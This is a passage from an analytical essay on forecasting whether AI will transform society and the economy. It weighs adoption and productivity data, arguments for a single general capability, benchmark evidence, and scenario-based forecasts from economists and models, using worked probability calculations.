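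These figures can all be accurate because they count different things. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the largest uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms have adopted it, but 91 per cent of employees work at a firm that has. The 78 per cent figure includes employees who never use AI themselves. The surveys also ask different questions, and some executives may overstate their use of AI because it sounds modern.

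Access to AI is much more common than intensive use. Realtid reports that people use AI in just under 6 per cent of American work hours. If 41 per cent of workers account for all of that use, they use AI for about one in seven of their work hours on average.

Even when AI is very helpful, it has a limited effect on productivity if people use it for few of their working hours. Jefferson cites a study in which AI tools let customer support agents resolve 14 per cent more problems an hour. If everyone got the same boost while using AI, but used it for only 6 per cent of their working hours, output per hour would rise by about 0.8 per cent overall. If they used it for half their hours, the gain would be 7 per cent. Realtid estimates that AI has so far added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth.

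Large companies are trying to use AI more intensively. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profits stayed at 37 per cent.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to detect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Fed staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they still consider large and lasting productivity gains likely.

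In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas interprets the data more optimistically, writing that newly revised figures do show signs of gains from AI. The disagreement is hard to settle because the statistics measure only total productivity, not what it would have been without AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, three months after Imas's update. Their argument from timing is hard to dismiss, since AI can't have caused a rise that began before people used it, though it could have helped to sustain that rise.

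Companies seem to notice the benefits of AI before they can measure them. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

Economists gave a similar account when Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, met technology executives and academics at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November 2026. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) sums up their description of current use as "wide but shallow". Some executives at the event reported more dramatic results. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that the head of the lending company Affirm claimed AI had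 made the company's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 per cent.

Both accounts could be true. Engineers at a technology company are among the heaviest users of AI, so their experience indicates what intensive use might achieve rather than what the average firm has achieved. The claim also came from the company's own chief executive, and Reuters' *US Fed’s Warsh says emerging technologies to have ‘significant impact’* describes much of the day's conversation as speculative.

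### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Optimists reply that AI doesn't face the obstacles that delayed electricity. A factory owner needed new motors and eventually a new building, whereas firms can reach AI through the computers and phones they already own. In the speech *AI And Central Banking*, Barr (2025), another Fed governor, notes that developers are building AI into standard workplace software and that few workers need special skills to use it. Most firms also rent AI by subscription, according to Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, a Czech summary of the Fed survey, so they don't have to wait for old equipment to wear out.

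Adoption lags have also been shrinking. In Waller's account, personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones 6, and AI is spreading faster still. This agrees with Comin and Hobijn's finding that countries have adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

The figures for access support the reply more than those for intensity of use. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores the high price of early computers and how many hours people spent using them. Trying a free chatbot once takes much less money and effort than buying a computer for an office and training the staff to use it.

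A stronger version of the reply is that AI can do its own integration work, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Agents could write the software that connects them to a firm's systems, search its documents for knowledge that new employees usually pick up from colleagues, and show staff how to use the results.

Among firms that didn't invest in AI in 2025, the main obstacles were inadequate company technology, a lack of skilled workers, fears about misuse of data, and uncertainty about what AI can do, according to Patria.cz. Capable agents could plausibly reduce the first two, but they might worsen fears about data, because an agent that integrates itself into a firm needs access to more of the firm's systems.

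McKinsey's results don't yet show that agents are solving the problem. If agents were integrating themselves well, the share of firms reporting some effect on profits should have risen as more large firms scaled them up. That share didn't rise, but a year is a short time, and the J-curve implies that costs come before gains. Competition could also lead firms to pass some of the benefit on to customers as lower prices instead of keeping it as profit.

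New firms may adopt AI faster because they have no old processes to replace. Brown reports that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs independently. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, said at the San Francisco event that the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year. If such firms displace their older competitors, an industry can adopt AI even if no established company changes how it works. But new businesses usually start small, and the number of launches doesn't measure their sales.

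This route is also slower in regulated industries. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Fed task force on jobs and productivity, argued at the same event that sectors such as health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". A medical-device start-up needs approval just as an established company does. Even so, the head of the health system Providence said that AI transcription was saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Regulation may delay for years the use of AI to diagnose patients without stopping its use to write up appointments.

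The share of work hours spent using AI is the most useful figure for testing the reply, because it combines how many people use AI with how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for August 2024. Measured from the top of that range, the share had risen to about 6 per cent by November 2025. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all work hours in about 22 more years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in about five. The two paths should be easy to tell apart by November 2028, when the slower one implies about 12 per cent of work hours and the faster one about 22.

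## Resting the forecast on one general capability

Defenders of the additive argument can accept most of the objections to it, including that applications share causes and that many small gains don't amount to transformation, and still keep its conclusion. They reply that most of the applications would come from one general capability, the ability of a single AI system to do most of the cognitive work that people do. Such a system wouldn't need a separate breakthrough for each application, just as a capable employee doesn't need a new invention for each task.

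A forecaster who relies on one general capability needs the probability that it arrives in time and the probability that it would transform society if it did. Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom are most useful on the first, while Dario Amodei, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse concentrate on the second.

### Several routes to one outcome

Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, published an early version of the argument in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he thought nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead to this, and that this did not matter.

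A decade later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- People work so closely with computers that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

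Vinge considered the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence a further reason for confidence. Only one route has to succeed, so his argument doesn't infer from one likely success that there will be enough successes. He thought that technical progress without superhuman intelligence would bring only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what a sceptic would say about a long list of products.

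The routes are not independent, though. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Suppose each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they were independent, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose the first three can succeed only if hardware improves enough, which has a 50 per cent chance, and that each then has a 60 per cent chance of success. Every route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 63 per cent.

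Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Philosophical critics of machine minds might be right. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off before anything "woke up". He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

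Vinge did not accept that people might choose to stop before reaching the Singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, because every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. Competition is a good reason to expect many attempts, but it doesn't show that one will succeed, let alone by a given date. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had thought it more probable than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century.

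Bostrom, a philosopher, offered a more cautious version in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Developers might borrow principles from the brain, work out intelligence mathematically, search for it with enormous computing power, or copy a particular brain in digital form. Improving human intelligence first would also speed up the computer science. Bostrom expected several of these paths to succeed eventually if scientific progress continued, but didn't know which would come first. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and said it could come much sooner or very much later.

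*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that having several possible paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that we will reach it. How much more likely depends on which paths could work. In a survey about which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on general AI chose brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a group of the hundred most cited AI researchers did. Bostrom's paths are also not independent, since he expected work on copying brains to contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone managed a complete copy. Such spillovers make success more likely than it would be if each group worked alone.

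### From the capability to its effects

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, assumes that "powerful AI" has arrived and asks what would happen in the next five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

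Amodei says the list of good AI applications is extremely long, but his argument doesn't depend on its length. He estimates that perhaps more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as gene editing or genome sequencing, which are made about once a year. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Most of them don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

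Amodei's figures are roughly consistent. If major discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the rest continues as before, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth, near the bottom of his range. To reach 100 years' worth in five, progress would have to be 20 times as fast, so the other half would have to speed up greatly too. Amodei expects most of that half to follow from the discoveries.

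The tenfold figure needs the most support. He points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many discoveries came years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial system CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Both observations have other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery get better funding and students for the next, and an idea that seems obvious afterwards may have been one of a thousand that looked equally promising at the time.

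Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to overcome every obstacle. Cells grow at their own pace, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He argues that these obstacles limit progress most at first, because over time a very capable AI could work around the ones it can't remove. For example, it could develop laboratory methods that make some animal experiments unnecessary.

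He also expects AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because the returns to further intelligence diminish. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress would stop there. If the objection is right, his forecast is too cautious. Diminishing returns could also weaken his forecast, because if extra intelligence soon adds little in AI research, a forecaster has to explain why it would add so much in biology.

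MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the broader claim that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Many people doubt the usual mechanism, in which AI repeatedly improves its own software. According to the LessWrong summary of the paper, we should still expect a century's progress in a decade without that loop, even if computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly, provided that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers".

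Their idea of transformation is also broader than growth. They worry about dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to seize resources in space. Any of these could change society profoundly while GDP rose at an ordinary rate. Readers who care mainly about growth can turn to Tom Davidson's model, which shows how output could grow explosively once machines can do the work of people.

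Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts that AI would cross a threshold if it adapted to new work faster than people can retrain. Earlier inventions could each do only some kinds of work, so people whose jobs disappeared moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Past the threshold, workers would no longer have that option. Newman compares this to the spread of a virus. If each infected person infects 0.9 others, 100 new cases shrink to about 12 after twenty rounds. If each infects 1.1 others, they grow to about 670. A small improvement near a threshold can therefore matter much more than a large one elsewhere.

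Newman's forecast of the largest changes depends on three things: AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that are almost as versatile, and advances in materials and manufacturing. All three have to happen, but they aren't independent, because capable AI should speed up work on the other two. He expects all this within fifty years and thinks it could come much sooner. His main evidence is how much computers have improved since 1975.

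Newman grants that regulation, bottlenecks and politics will slow things down "for a while". To show how AI might eventually get around them, he imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building more robots. Their number doubles every year for ten years, then every six months for ten more, reaching about ten trillion by 2075. The robots need no permits there and put nobody out of work. The scenario shows that such obstacles may not last forever, but it assumes the hardest part, that robots can reproduce themselves without supplies or help from Earth.

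One of Newman's readers questions whether AI is becoming more adaptable. When GPT-4o couldn't transcribe the handwriting of the reader's father, nobody could teach it to, and the family had to wait for a newer model, Gemini 3, which could. If AI improves mainly through new releases, its developers are doing much of the adapting, and Newman's threshold may be further away than we would infer from rising test scores.

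### What the list still contributes

With C for the arrival of the general capability in time and T for transformation by the forecast date, the calculation becomes:

P(T) = P(C) × P(T given C) + P(not C) × P(T given not C)

Suppose the general capability has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 70 per cent chance of transforming society. If it does not arrive, a long list of narrower applications has a 5 per cent chance of transforming society. The total chance of transformation is then 57 per cent. If the forecaster finds enough new applications to double the 5 per cent, the total rises only to 58 per cent. Raising the chance of the capability from 80 to 90 per cent would instead raise the total to about 64 per cent.

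The same thing happens in the earlier example of forty applications with one shared condition. Raising the number of applications to a hundred leaves the chance of ten or more successes at about 20 per cent, because forty were already enough to produce ten successes if the condition holds, and a hundred are still far too few if it doesn't.

If the two main probabilities in the first example were equal, each would have to be about 97 per cent for transformation to be 95 per cent likely. A forecaster could still be nearly certain, but would need evidence about the capability and its effects to justify it.

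The definition of the capability also has to stay the same throughout. A modest definition, such as passing most professional exams, might give a 90 per cent chance of arrival and a 40 per cent chance of transformation if it arrives. A demanding one like Amodei's might give 40 per cent and 90 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives 36 per cent under either definition. But a forecaster who combines the chance of arrival from the modest definition with the chance of transformation from the demanding one gets 81 per cent, which neither definition supports.

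Timing matters just as much. If the capability arrives in 2038, the effects Amodei predicts would follow by 2048, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to take decades.

The list still helps in estimating the second probability, though sorting its applications is more useful than counting them. A forecaster can separate those that a general capability would complete from those that would still need a trial, a machine or a change in the law. If most of the valuable applications are in the second group, transformation soon after the capability arrives is less likely.

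### Learning from the first results

An early success is also evidence that the shared condition holds. In the example, each application has a 42 per cent chance of success if the condition holds and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success therefore multiplies the odds that the condition holds by 0.42/0.02, or 21, and a failure multiplies them by 0.58/0.98, or about 0.59.

The condition's initial 20 per cent chance of holding corresponds to odds of 0.25. If two of the first five applications succeed and three fail, the new odds are:

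0.25 × 21² × 0.59³ ≈ 23

That is a probability of 96 per cent. The table shows the other common results.

| Successes among the first five | Probability that the condition holds | Expected successes among the other 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 |
| One | 39% | 6 |
| Two | 96% | 14 |

Before seeing any results, the forecaster expected 3.5 successes among those 35 applications. A few results can therefore change the forecast far more than adding any number of applications to the list. The most likely outcome for five applications is that none succeeds, with a probability of about 74 per cent, so someone who believes in the general capability should be ready for disappointing results.

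Real successes are much weaker evidence than this. Developers usually try the easiest applications first, and those may succeed whether or not a general capability is coming. Suppose the first five each have a 60 per cent chance of success if the condition holds and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each success then only doubles the odds that the condition holds. Two successes and three failures would lower its probability from 20 to about 16 per cent, because the forecaster should have expected three successes if it held.

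The early applications may also depend on a capability narrower than the general one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes reliable at everything on the list, a 40 per cent chance that it becomes reliable only at software, and a 40 per cent chance of neither. The first five applications are all software, and each has a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in either of the first two cases and a 2 per cent chance in the third. If two of the five succeed, the probability of the general capability rises to only 33 per cent, while the probability that AI is reliable only at software rises to 66 per cent. More successes in software would not help distinguish between these two cases, but a success in a quite different field, such as running a warehouse, could.

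Publicity also biases the forecast, because companies announce the pilot projects that worked and quietly end many that didn't. A forecaster who hears about two successes but not about the ten failures will raise the forecast when they should lower it. An impressive demonstration also doesn't count as a success if the application isn't widely used.

### Evidence up to October 2026

Tests of general ability avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on adoption. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which barely changes the trend. By May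 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

A longer horizon is good evidence for the kind of independence that Amodei's definition requires. But a hospital or a bank needs a system that completes far more than half of its tasks. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed beyond that point.

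ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve, comes closer to Newman's idea of adaptability because it tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. At its release in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context.

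A rise from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can't handle novelty. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that the model's underlying ability is greater than the standard figure indicates. But it also suggests that some of the model's success depends on the engineering around it, which an ordinary firm might have to repeat for its own work. The foundation says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence.

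How much research AI can do matters most to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share deserves some caution. Even so, a much smaller increase over six months would be striking.

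If the 26 per cent of the work that AI leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous or speed up the remaining work as well. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. But if AI's share kept rising, the same finding would be expected shortly before a large acceleration, since at 90 per cent the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the last parts of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first.

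Together, these results should make a general capability seem considerably more likely to anyone who doubted that AI could handle long or unfamiliar tasks. They are much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because none of them measures robots, clinical trials or how quickly firms reorganise, and those largely determine the second probability.

### Inevitable, or only likely

Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong transformationalists", who consider transformation from AI inevitable, from "weak" ones, who consider it probable. They place Vinge and Ray Kurzweil in the strong group. Bostrom belongs in the weak group, because he wrote in 2009 that a transition to "posthumanity" requires current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and that neither is guaranteed.

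Fisher and Severini think that anyone who expects such AI soon has to defend three claims: that a non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that long-run history is a sound guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who says that transformation is inevitable has to be certain of all three, which they think takes something closer to faith than to science.

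In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had extrapolated from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil argues more carefully that although each technology eventually levels off, a new one then takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks overall progress will level off too.

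Past data can't easily settle that dispute. Take one quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, after ten at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. For the first five years, any realistic measurement error would hide the difference. Sceptics face the same problem when they guess the ceiling. Modis once used such a curve to suggest that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

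Fisher and Severini also warn against treating surveys of experts as independent support. Bostrom used such surveys in *Superintelligence*, but people who already take general AI seriously are more likely to answer them. In one, only 31 per cent of those invited responded, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. If the respondents got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil, their answers are not fully independent evidence for those writers' argument.

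Their economic evidence is more direct. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so keeping up the same pace of progress takes ever more effort. If ideas get harder to find as progress accumulates, not merely as years pass, then after a century of progress each further advance would take about 200 times as much effort. Making that century of progress in a decade would eventually take about 2,000 times today's research effort. Amodei's millions of fast copies might supply that much thinking, but they would not supply 2,000 times as many laboratories.

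Forecasters who claim only a high probability can answer much of this criticism. They don't have to settle what intelligence is, because a system that does a scientist's work has the same economic effect whether or not it understands anything. They also don't need exponential progress to continue forever, only long enough to produce the capability. The three claims are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities could understate how likely the conclusion is. Fisher and Severini concede that the case is "not impossible", especially in its weaker form, and say they don't mean to delegitimise it.

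However, this reply makes the forecast less certain than the long list of applications seemed to make it. If each of the three claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all three are true is 73 per cent. A government would be reckless to ignore such a high probability of so large a change, but it is well short of near-certainty. The figure also covers only the arrival of the capability and does not account for doubts about adoption or bottlenecks.

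Claims of inevitability can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and states that believe the capability is coming anyway have a strong incentive to build it first. If enough of them race for that reason, their belief will have helped bring it about. People who expect a dangerous transformation may instead try to delay it. Vinge assumed that such attempts would always fail. A forecaster who claims only a high probability has to estimate how likely these attempts are to succeed and include that in the chance that the capability arrives by the date in question.

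## Forecasting the whole directly and by scenario

A forecaster can also estimate overall social change directly, without starting from a list of applications. The usual method is to describe a few scenarios for AI, give each one a probability, and estimate how likely societal transformation is within each. A forecast that depends on one general capability already has this form, with one scenario in which the capability arrives in time and another in which it doesn't. Adding more scenarios allows for outcomes between these two.

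### The law of total probability

Suppose that the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ cover every possibility and that exactly one of them will happen. The probability of transformation, T, is then:

P(T) = P(S₁) × P(T given S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(T given Sₙ)

Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. The same weighting works for averages, so multiplying the expected growth in each scenario by the scenario's probability and adding the results gives the overall expected growth.

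This method treats a common cause, such as the reliability of language models, as a difference between scenarios, so the forecaster no longer has to guess how strongly dozens of applications are correlated. It also makes near-certainty harder to reach by accident, because a scenario can't add more to the total probability than its own probability. If transformation is very unlikely in a scenario that has a 40 per cent chance, the total can't be much above 60 per cent, however many applications succeed in the other scenarios.

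### What economists expect in each scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. A further 401 people from the general public completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

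Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can review research literature as well as a good doctoral student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, make rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
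- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe abilities rather than adoption, so to forecast AI's economic effects, respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

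| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 100% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The economists forecast overall growth separately, so the weighted average of the three scenarios is a useful check:

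0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

It agrees with their overall forecast, although medians don't have to combine this neatly.

The economists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4 per cent. Suppose that transformation were certain in both. For the total to reach 90 per cent, its probability under slow progress would still have to be:

(0.90 − 0.614) / 0.386 ≈ 0.74

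For the overall probability of transformation to be 95 per cent, its probability under slow progress would have to be 87 per cent. Yet under slow progress the economists expect labour productivity to grow at about today's rate, even in 2050. Someone who accepts their probabilities can therefore call transformation nearly certain only if they think it is likely even when AI remains an assistant.

If the forecast is for 2050, slow progress until 2030 still leaves plenty of time for faster progress later. But 74 per cent is a demanding figure even then, and a believer would need evidence about the years after 2030.

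Transformation is also far from certain in the other two scenarios. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast is for total factor productivity to grow by 2.0 per cent a year by 2030 and 2.5 per cent by 2050, compared with about 1 per cent now. Even the higher figure is below the threshold of tripled productivity growth. But the economists were much less certain about growth under rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues combined their individual ranges, the result was a 10 per cent chance of GDP growth above 8.4 per cent a year in the late 2040s.

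The other groups expected more growth under rapid progress, especially in the long run.

| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI could also change how many people work. At the start of 2025, 62.6 per cent of American adults were working or looking for work. The economists expect that share to fall to 59.2 per cent by 2050 under slow progress and 55.0 per cent under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues estimate the difference between the two scenarios at roughly 10 million people. It would hardly show in the official unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job.

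### Asking about AI's total impact

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, also has a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month for three years. One question asks, without specifying applications or scenarios, how AI's total effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The median expert expects AI to be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

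That answer can be consistent with a forecast of 2.5 per cent growth. American income per person has grown about 2 per cent a year over the past century, doubling about every 35 years, as electricity, cars and computers spread. If AI is the next such technology, it could matter as much as electricity and only keep growth at its usual rate. It is harder to imagine ordinary growth alongside change on the scale of the invention of farming.

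A question about total impact covers effects that nobody thought to list, such as changes in politics or war, but it is vague. Two experts could agree on everything AI will do by 2040 and still disagree about whether its impact matches that of electricity, and no statistic will settle the disagreement.

### Three futures from one model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates growth from explicit assumptions instead of asking people to predict it. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops Claude. It projects the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The top of the table gives the main assumptions for 2030, and the bottom gives the results.

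| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
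| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, productivity in the model grows by 1 per cent a year, so only the extreme scenario exceeds the tripled rate. A single year of such growth doesn't show that it would last.

No single assumption accounts for the difference between the scenarios. A close approximation to the model's productivity gain comes from multiplying labour's 60 per cent share of income by the share of work affected, the share in which people use AI, and the gain where they use it. The gain has to be a natural logarithm, which is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one:

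Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.7 per cent

Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 ≈ 14.4 per cent

The full model gives 0.7 and 13.4 per cent. The approximate results differ by a factor of 20, although none of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three. The extreme assumptions are also likely to hold together, because better AI would probably be able to do more work, attract more users and help each user more. If each of the three assumptions had a 20 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be less than 1 per cent if they were independent, but could be 20 per cent if they had one common cause.

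Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from investment. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 per cent more capital, such as computers and buildings, than it would without AI. AI would raise GDP by 21 per cent instead of 32 if investors responded much less readily to higher returns, and by 43 per cent if they supplied as much capital as firms wanted without requiring a higher return. Faster research contributes very little by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold it back. Korinek and colleagues think the model probably understates this contribution, since it omits some ways research and automation could accelerate each other.

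They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that the data so far can't rule any of them out. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Someone would have to assign each scenario a probability before using the law of total probability to combine them into a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the three scenarios probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Expected growth in 2030 is then 4.9 per cent, close to the baseline of 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. But reporting only the average would hide a disagreement about growth above 10 per cent, which Moll and Imas think is extremely unlikely and this forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance.

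Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect AI to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They entered each person's answers into the model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in the year to 2030, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI. That extra output, spread over five years, would bring average growth to about 3.7 per cent a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast average growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 per cent.

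The two groups answered at different times, and people willing to answer all the detailed questions may be unusual. Still, the gap suggests that people's estimates of AI's separate effects may imply much more growth than they would predict for the whole economy. Their direct forecasts could be too low, because few people can work out the combined effect in their heads. The model's result could also be too high, because it leaves out recessions, financial crises and other setbacks that people may have in mind when they predict growth.

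### Fourteen published forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's model. If we use the midpoint of each published range, the median is about 0.7 points and the mean is about 4.2. Two very large estimates pull the mean above the other 12.

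The two large estimates describe what would happen under demanding assumptions, so a forecast that uses them has to weight each by the probability that its assumptions hold. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's estimate, AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 per cent a year and wages fall by about 85 per cent. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's model, says he doesn't expect average American growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

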